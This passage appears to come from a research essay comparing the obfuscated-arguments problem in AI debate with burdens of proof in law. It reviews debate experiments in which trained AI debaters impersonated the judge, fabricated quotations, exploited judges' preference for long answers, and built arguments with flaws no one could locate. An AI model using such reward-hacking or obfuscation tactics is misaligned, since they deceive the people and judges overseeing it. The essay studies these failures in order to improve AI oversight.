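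Allen and Lively (2004), in *Burdens of Persuasion in Civil Cases*, trace the conflict to two accepted ideas: that trials should keep errors down, and that the burden of persuasion applies to each element rather than to the case as a whole, as in the standard jury instruction. A mistake about any one element makes a finding of liability wrong. Irvine's University of Chicago dissertation reports that some states' jury instructions themselves contain the conflict.

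If jurors multiplied the probabilities of the elements, a plaintiff would have to prove each of four independent elements to about 84% to bring the whole claim above 50%. With twenty elements, each would need about 97%. A plaintiff could then lose because the law happened to divide the claim into more parts, even with equally good evidence for each part.

Elements often aren't independent, and this can make the paradox better or worse. The same engineer's testimony might support both the defect and the cause of the crash, so that both are true or both are false. If four elements each had a probability of 0.8 and were all true or all false together, the whole claim would also have a probability of 0.8. But if their errors never coincided, the claim's probability would fall to 0.2. The stability value describes this worst case, in which four errors of 20% add up to an 80% error in the conclusion.

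An obfuscated argument would easily pass a standard of proof that applied only to individual elements. Each of the 1,024 final steps in the formal-logic construction would satisfy even the criminal standard, so a fact-finder who judged the steps only one at a time would always accept the false conclusion.

Pardo and Allen (2007), in *Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation*, reject the assumption that fact-finders work by assigning probabilities to elements. They think legal proof is more like inference in science or daily life, where people believe whatever best explains what they have observed. Under their theory of relative plausibility, a civil fact-finder compares the two sides' whole explanations and finds for the side with the better one. *How plausible is the relative plausibility theory of proof?*, a commentary on the theory, places it among accounts that treat legal reasoning as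 holistic and explanatory rather than atomistic and probabilistic.

Suppose the plaintiff's full account of the brake failure has a 41% chance of being true, and the manufacturer's account, in which the driver pressed the wrong pedal, has a 25% chance. The remaining 34% belongs to explanations neither side has offered. The plaintiff's account is the better of the two, so the plaintiff wins. The manufacturer's account also has several parts, so multiplying the probabilities of the parts lowers the probability of both accounts.

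This explains how a sensible jury might find for the plaintiff without making an arithmetic mistake, but it doesn't make the plaintiff's account more likely to be true. In this example, the verdict would be wrong more often than right if every element had to hold. In *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism*, Wittlin argues that the conjunction problem affects relative plausibility as well as the probabilistic theory, although she doesn't think it seriously threatens accuracy under either.

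Pardo and Allen (2018), in *Relative Plausibility and its Critics*, reply to several such objections. Some critics accept that explanations may give a better overall account of legal proof, but try to rescue a probabilistic view of the burden of proof because of the conjunction problem. Pardo and Allen maintain that none of the alternatives explains legal proof better than their own account. Clermont instead uses fuzzy logic, in which a conjunction ordinarily has the same value as its weakest part, so four elements at 0.8 each are still at 0.8 together.

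None of this would change the stability of a claim in prover-estimator debate, where one false element would still defeat a conjunction. The debaters' rewards depend on whether the estimates match the truth, so a conjunction with a 59% chance of being false has to count as probably false, even if it is the best explanation available.

Comparing whole explanations could still help a judge faced with an obfuscated argument. In the RSA-2048 example, a judge who examines each claim about intervals finds nothing wrong. A judge who compares explanations would also ask why a reliable test reported that the number was composite. The honest debater can explain this result, while the dishonest debater has to dismiss it as a mistake. But if the honest side's only evidence is an expert's feeling that something is wrong, its explanation will seem less convincing than a detailed argument in which every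 step seems right.

### Barnes's objection

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol, Barnes admired the technical work but wrote in the comments that she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post. She also thought the preprint's title, with its claim to avoid obfuscation, was a little misleading.

Her objection concerns completeness, since she had never doubted that a judge could get soundness by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. Prover-estimator debate is an improvement because a dishonest prover gains nothing by claiming that RSA-2048 has no factors. But an honest prover with a long conjunctive proof still isn't assured a useful reward.

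Barnes read the 2025 definition as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate, including conjunctions and proofs. The corrected version replaces this exclusion with a penalty that grows with the length of the conjunction. The correction probably makes little practical difference for the honest physics trees, which were long and conjunctive.

Brown-Cohen and Irving had already conceded much of this. They wrote in their post that they offer one route to stability and don't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Barnes said in her first comment that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for recursive methods, and Irving replied, "I agree with this!" He didn't directly answer her later remark about the original examples.

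Barnes thought the problem might still be manageable because it may be rare, either because obfuscated arguments are harder to construct than she had thought or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She allowed that the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. A trial lawyer would find this advice familiar, since a lawyer who can prove the date of a meeting from a diary, a phone record and a hotel bill will use all three.

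The other possibility is a protocol that can tell whether debaters would know where a flaw was if one existed. Mathematicians who understand the primality test can quickly say whether a proposed lemma in its proof is right, even if the proof is long. Nobody similarly understands which interval contains a factor. A judge who could reliably detect this difference could trust the long proof and distrust the claims about intervals, although both are conjunctions.

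Irving pointed out that a stable argument also needs a prover who knows the answers to its subclaims. Otherwise someone could rewrite a fragile argument using algebra that spreads any error over many new subclaims, much like the code in Guan and colleagues' rewinding method. The rewritten argument would look stable because it had many separate checks, but the prover might be unable to answer any of them.

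Pfau suggested a way to test how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters see a textbook proof, and a judge who can't see it has to decide whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics won't settle the question. The honest debater has to argue that one proof is more natural than the other, and Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence for that would look like. Some legal questions are similar. Three more witnesses can strengthen a finding about a traffic light, but it isn't obvious what would count as three independent reasons to think a driver acted unreasonably.

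### Knowing whether the evidence is independent

Independent evidence can make even a long chain much more reliable. Suppose that each of the twenty links in the chain of custody rests on one record with a 90% chance of being right. The chance that at least one record is wrong is 88%. Now suppose that each link has five independent records, each still 90% reliable, and the fact-finder goes with the majority. The chance of an error falls to less than 1% per link and about 16% for the whole chain.

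Brown-Cohen and Irving credit this idea to the mathematician John von Neumann. They used it to prove that, under the 2025 definition, an argument has a stable version whenever there is enough independent evidence for each point a human has to judge. But somebody has to know that the evidence is independent. If the five records for each link are copies of one logbook, a majority of them is no more reliable than the logbook, and the chance of an error somewhere in the chain is 88% again.

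A mistake about this can damage soundness as well as completeness. Once a developer replaces the question "Did the sample pass safely from Smith to Jones?" with "Do most of these records indicate that it did?", the protocol rewards correct answers to the second question. If all the records share an error, an honest prover will report their contents correctly and be wrong about the sample.

The judge can't detect the problem by checking whether the records agree, because five accurate records would agree and so would five copies of the same false entry. Asking the judge more questions about the records' contents won't help either, because the judge needs to know how each record was made. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge with three pieces of evidence for a claim could accurately say whether the pieces are independent, but leave the question open.

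Litigation has tools for uncovering some shared causes of error. A lawyer can ask two witnesses under oath whether they discussed their evidence, and a document's history may show that it was copied from another. Other shared causes are harder to uncover, such as the resemblance between fingerprints that probably misled all four examiners in the Mayfield case.

The fact-finder's own errors can also be linked. A juror who distrusts people with a certain accent may wrongly reject all five witnesses to the red light. In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner raised a similar worry about AI debate, that a human judge might consistently rate negative-sounding claims as improbable. A prover that writes and chooses the subclaims could exploit this by phrasing them to suit its case. The estimator would then have a problem either way, because it would have to disagree with the judge or give inconsistent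 probabilities. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue and said protocols might be able to resist some forms of it.

A prover who chooses the evidence can also make it look independent when it isn't. A manufacturer might present ten safety reports by ten engineers without mentioning that all ten used figures from the same faulty sensor. An opponent who knew about the sensor could expose this with one question. If neither side knew, the ten reports would seem to be the kind of argument that prover-estimator debate is meant to reward.

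## How much can the record of litigation tell us about trained AI debaters?

Lawyers have long argued over evidence like those ten safety reports before fallible judges and juries, often with prison or millions of dollars at stake. In 2020, O'Keefe proposed in *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* that designers of AI debate should learn from this experience. Debates in parliaments and election campaigns also have high stakes, but they restrict speakers less and aim less at the truth.

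By default, US courts admit almost any relevant evidence, meaning evidence that makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Most of the other rules of evidence are exceptions, and many exist because jurors make predictable mistakes. For example, Federal Rule of Evidence 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury, confusing the issues or wasting time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Other rules restrict evidence about a person's character or a witness's past convictions. O'Keefe suggested using the rules to identify kinds of argument that mislead people. Developers could train debaters to avoid such arguments, or have a mediator remove them before the judge sees them.

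A reader objected that the rules have probably evolved to serve the legal system's purposes in general, which have a complicated relationship to truth. The reader added that the people who changed the rules may have been wrong about which evidence leads to bad decisions. O'Keefe replied that the legal system mostly pursues aims other than truth outside evidence law, for instance through time limits on lawsuits, which bring disputes to an end. He gave lawyer-client privilege as one of a few exceptions, and said that courts interpret such privileges narrowly because they get in the way of the truth.

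That answer explains well what the rules are for, but it doesn't show that they work. A rule meant to help courts find the truth can fail for a century if nobody compares verdicts with what happened. A mediator applying Rule 403 would also struggle with an obfuscated argument, since each of its 1,024 final steps can be relevant, brief and clear.

### What the court record leaves out

The court cases in the earlier sections include no clear instance of the obfuscated arguments problem. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because when an obfuscated argument succeeds, nobody locates the flaw and the win looks like any other. The mistakes about Sally Clark and Brandon Mayfield came to light because somebody found hospital records in her case and another man's fingerprints in his. If 100 obfuscated arguments had won in court, and each had an independent 1% chance of coming to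 light, there would still be a 37% chance that nobody knew of any.

Researchers also rarely know the right answer to a case. A verdict records what a jury decided, and in most cases nothing turns up later to confirm or contradict it. The exceptions aren't a fair sample, since they are the cases where outside evidence happened to exist.

Most civil suits never reach a verdict. Priest and Klein (1984) explained why the ones that do are unusual. The two sides tend to settle when they agree about what a court would probably do, so the cases that go to trial are mostly those where they disagree.

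This selection would hide obfuscated arguments in particular. Suppose a plaintiff uses an obfuscated argument to claim $1 million. Both sides know the claim is false, and both think a jury has a 50% chance of accepting it. A trial would cost each side $100,000. On average, the plaintiff would net $400,000 from a trial and the defendant would pay a total of $600,000, so both would do better to settle for any amount in between.

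Now suppose the two sides honestly disagree, with the plaintiff putting its chance of winning at 80% and the defendant putting the plaintiff's chance at 20%. The plaintiff expects to gain $700,000 from a trial and the defendant expects to pay $300,000, so no settlement suits both. Trials would therefore include many honest disagreements, which don't meet condition 1, and few disputes in which both sides know the claim is false. Some defendants would still fight a false claim on principle or to discourage other claims, but many would settle.

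When an honest party does lose at trial, the reason may have nothing to do with the argument. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) reviews criticisms of adversarial trials. One side may have a more skilful lawyer, and US prosecutors usually have more money than the defence and better access to forensic laboratories. Lawyers can also withhold evidence to surprise their opponents. AI developers can avoid much of this by using the same model on both sides, so a court case decided by unequal lawyers is a poor guide to AI debate.

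Some countries rely instead on a neutral magistrate who investigates the case and presents the evidence. Michael and colleagues point out that developers can't simply copy this, because they would need an AI system that already had an incentive to seek the truth, and debate is supposed to supply that incentive.

### Lawyers get little practice at fooling one judge

A lawyer who tried one case a month for 40 years would try 480 cases, before many different judges and juries. In experiments reported in 2026, Wells and colleagues trained AI debaters in runs of 100 steps, with 512 debates per step. Each run included 51,200 debates, more than a hundred times the lawyer's career total, and cost around $250. The same judge scored all of the debates and never learned from its mistakes.

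Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely if it earns a high score, and can produce tactics that no lawyer would try. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used it to train a Google model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model judging the solutions. Without an opponent, the model learned to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

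This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system learns to get a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. A lawyer can't win a case by reading out a favourable verdict in the closing speech, because everyone can see who is speaking, so the record of litigation gives little warning of this tactic.

The same may be true of obfuscated arguments. Barnes said that people may not be naturally good at the strategy even if machine learning models could be. If lawyers seldom use it, that may be because they haven't had enough practice to discover it, and a trained debater would have far more.

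### Debates about a hidden text

Experiments have an advantage over court cases because researchers can choose questions with known answers. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science fiction stories. Two debaters read a story and defended opposite answers to a question about it. The judge could see only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story that the software marked as genuine.

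In a comparison condition called consultancy, the judges questioned a single expert, who defended the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time.

The researchers saw no significant problem with obfuscated arguments, whereas Barnes and Christiano had found that a dishonest debater could "frequently construct" them in the 2020 physics debates. The difference in subject probably matters a great deal. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters, perhaps 20 minutes of reading, and both debaters had the full text. If one misrepresented the plot, the other could look up the passage and quote it, much as a litigator could find a damaging memo in a very small pile of documents.

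The judges' mistakes fit this explanation. The judges got 24 debates wrong, and in 11 of those the researchers thought the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. The researchers classed only one of the 24 as hard for even an attentive judge to follow. A debater who overlooks a useful passage can find it by reading more carefully, so those 11 cases fail condition 4.

The experiment could easily have missed a rare problem, too. If 1% of debates contained an obfuscated argument, a sample of 154 would have a 21% chance of including none. Michael and colleagues also warn that their dishonest debaters may have overlooked strong strategies or given up too early, and that either mistake is hard to detect from transcripts.

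The experiment also used GPT-4 as the debater. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 was a worse liar than the human experts. When it defended a wrong answer as a consultant, judges rejected that answer 87% of the time, so the experiment was a weak test of what a skilled dishonest system could do.

Later experiments with AI debaters gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate has helped more when the text was hidden from the judge than when the judge could read it. Some of the benefit may therefore come from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from helping the judge check an argument.

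### Weak judges on code, logic and maths

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on problems that the judge could see in full. One AI system proposed a solution, a second copy of it acted as critic and could agree or disagree, and a weaker system judged whether the solution was right. The problems were programming tasks with automatic tests and logic puzzles with exact answers. Their later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added competition maths.

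The table gives the judge's macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. In the last column, the judge saw only the solution.

| Task | Debater and judge | Debate | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
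| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

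Debate was clearly better than consultancy in five of the eight rows: both logic pairings, the first two maths pairings and the first code pairing. The second maths result is less impressive because the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution. The critic only corrected mistakes that the proposer's speeches had led the judge to make.

Where debate helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions. But the judge often seemed to trust the critic instead of checking what it said. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (roughly the share of cases it got right) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. For the stronger models, further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference.

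These experiments could not have revealed much about obfuscation. The proposer normally gave the answer it thought was right, so condition 1 was not met even when the answer was wrong. The solutions were also short enough for the critic to read in full. One commenter objected that without a debater assigned to the wrong side, this was hardly adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader." Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version isn't adversarial and said they planned to train systems on both versions.

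Their transcripts might still contain something close to an instance of the problem. Suppose the critic correctly rejected a program but couldn't name an input that would make it fail, and the judge accepted the program. The critic would have known, or strongly suspected, that the program was wrong without locating the bug. Researchers could easily count such cases, although a longer search would probably find most of the bugs.

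### Training a solver against a critic

Kenton and colleagues went further by training the debaters, so they could see whether new tactics emerged. A solver wrote a solution to a competition maths problem, and a critic argued that it was wrong. A weaker judge then decided whether the solver's final answer was right. The solver and critic were copies of the same model and competed for a fixed reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

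Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval of its solutions kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed stable through further training. A solver trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

Accuracy held up, which is the most useful result for our question. If the solver had learned to win with wrong solutions that the critic couldn't fault, accuracy should have fallen while the judge's approval rose, as happened without a critic. So obfuscation did not become the solver's main strategy. This is better evidence than anything in the court record because the researchers could compare the judge's decisions with the right answers.

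The experiment doesn't rule out occasional obfuscation, though. About a quarter of the solver's answers were still wrong at the peak, and it did not establish why the critic failed to expose each one. The critic could also read the whole solution, unlike a debater facing a tree with a billion final steps.

The judge scored only the final answer, and a solution can contain a bad step and still reach the right answer. Kenton and colleagues note that a judge who spots a flaw may therefore have to solve the problem independently to know who should win. This makes the experiment a poor test of whether finding a flaw settles a debate.

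They also told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, making unexplained leaps in its reasoning and sometimes failing to hide what it was doing. As training continued, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as before. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than misleading the judge. But competition maths problems usually have solutions that fit on a page or two. Honesty may not be easier on questions like those in the physics debates, where an honest argument could need dozens of steps and still leave a layperson unsure.

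### Critics who cheat

When Kenton and colleagues let the critic write as much as it liked, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge was too impressed by length. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented this. With an even weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solver's text or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question.

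In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter account of the same work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. They care only about the solver's first answer, which is all a user would see, so they don't count a lie by the critic as a failure of the protocol.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the 150-word limit may keep the critic from making some substantive points, so that the judge misses subtle errors. The limit would be especially hard on an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument, because the debater would have to explain both why it is sure that the conclusion is wrong and why it can't point to the bad step.

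In Wells and colleagues' training runs, the proposer became better at maths while judge hacking got worse. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to denounce every solution in harsh and often vague terms. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first said the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues point out that the proposer was already close to its limit on an easier set of problems, and think this led Wells and colleagues to restrict how long their debaters could reason.

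These vague attacks are the reverse of an obfuscated argument, because the argument is true and the dishonest side claims there must be a mistake somewhere. A judge who accepts such complaints would reject many obfuscated arguments, but would also reject true ones. The experiments therefore show a loss of completeness more clearly than a loss of soundness. They don't test whether a judge could tell a dishonest complaint from one made by an honest debater who can't find the flaw.

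### Training the proposed repair

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to carry out prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to cope with obfuscation. They used reading-comprehension questions from the same collection that Michael and colleagues used. The trained models were small, with one to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). More capable AI systems judged the final subclaims.

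The models barely learned. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities didn't steadily improve. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

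Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives don't reliably produce the intended behaviour in training, and that the failure isn't merely a matter of scale. Their results support the first claim better than the second. If a model can't write a relevant subclaim, its failure doesn't establish whether a more capable model would learn the protocol. They list model size among their limitations, and their largest model took four days to train for 120 rounds.

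We can learn even less about obfuscation from the experiment. Guan and Hou kept the debates short, did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation. A prover has to be fairly skilled to write a long, plausible argument whose flaw nobody can find, and theirs couldn't reliably write a coherent two-step argument.

### What a direct test would need

Geoffrey Irving, who works on debate at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote in a 2025 comment on his and Brown-Cohen's announcement of prover-estimator debate that experiments since the original work on obfuscation had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem." He added that this had discouraged researchers from studying the problem in detail, and that the institute hoped to build datasets to probe it and start more experiments with people. Some of the 2026 experiments used much stronger models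 than the earlier ones, but none was designed to look for unlocated flaws.

In the same discussion, Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and requiring very high reliability. She was less interested in experiments that show a statistically significant improvement over some baseline, because they need many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. The 84% accuracy that Michael and colleagues reported is a significant improvement on 74%, but it is not a success by her standard, because it falls short of the 90% target in the physics experiments.

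A direct test would use arguments with a flaw that the researchers know about and the debaters can't find. Researchers can make such arguments by using the product of two large primes whose values they know, or by planting an error in a long argument. They could tell both debaters that the conclusion is false, mix in true arguments of the same length and form, and compare how often the judge accepts each kind. If the judge accepted 80 out of 100 true arguments and 78 out of 100 obfuscated ones, the debate would have been almost useless for telling them apart. Guan and Hou recommend a similar test, with many levels of subclaims, hidden errors and some branches that are much harder to check than others.

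That would show what happens when a debater uses an obfuscated argument, but not whether training would lead a debater to invent one. To find out, researchers would have to train debaters over many thousands of rounds, rewarding them for winning, on questions where the honest side has no short proof. They would then have to compare the winning answers with an answer key hidden from the debaters and the judge.
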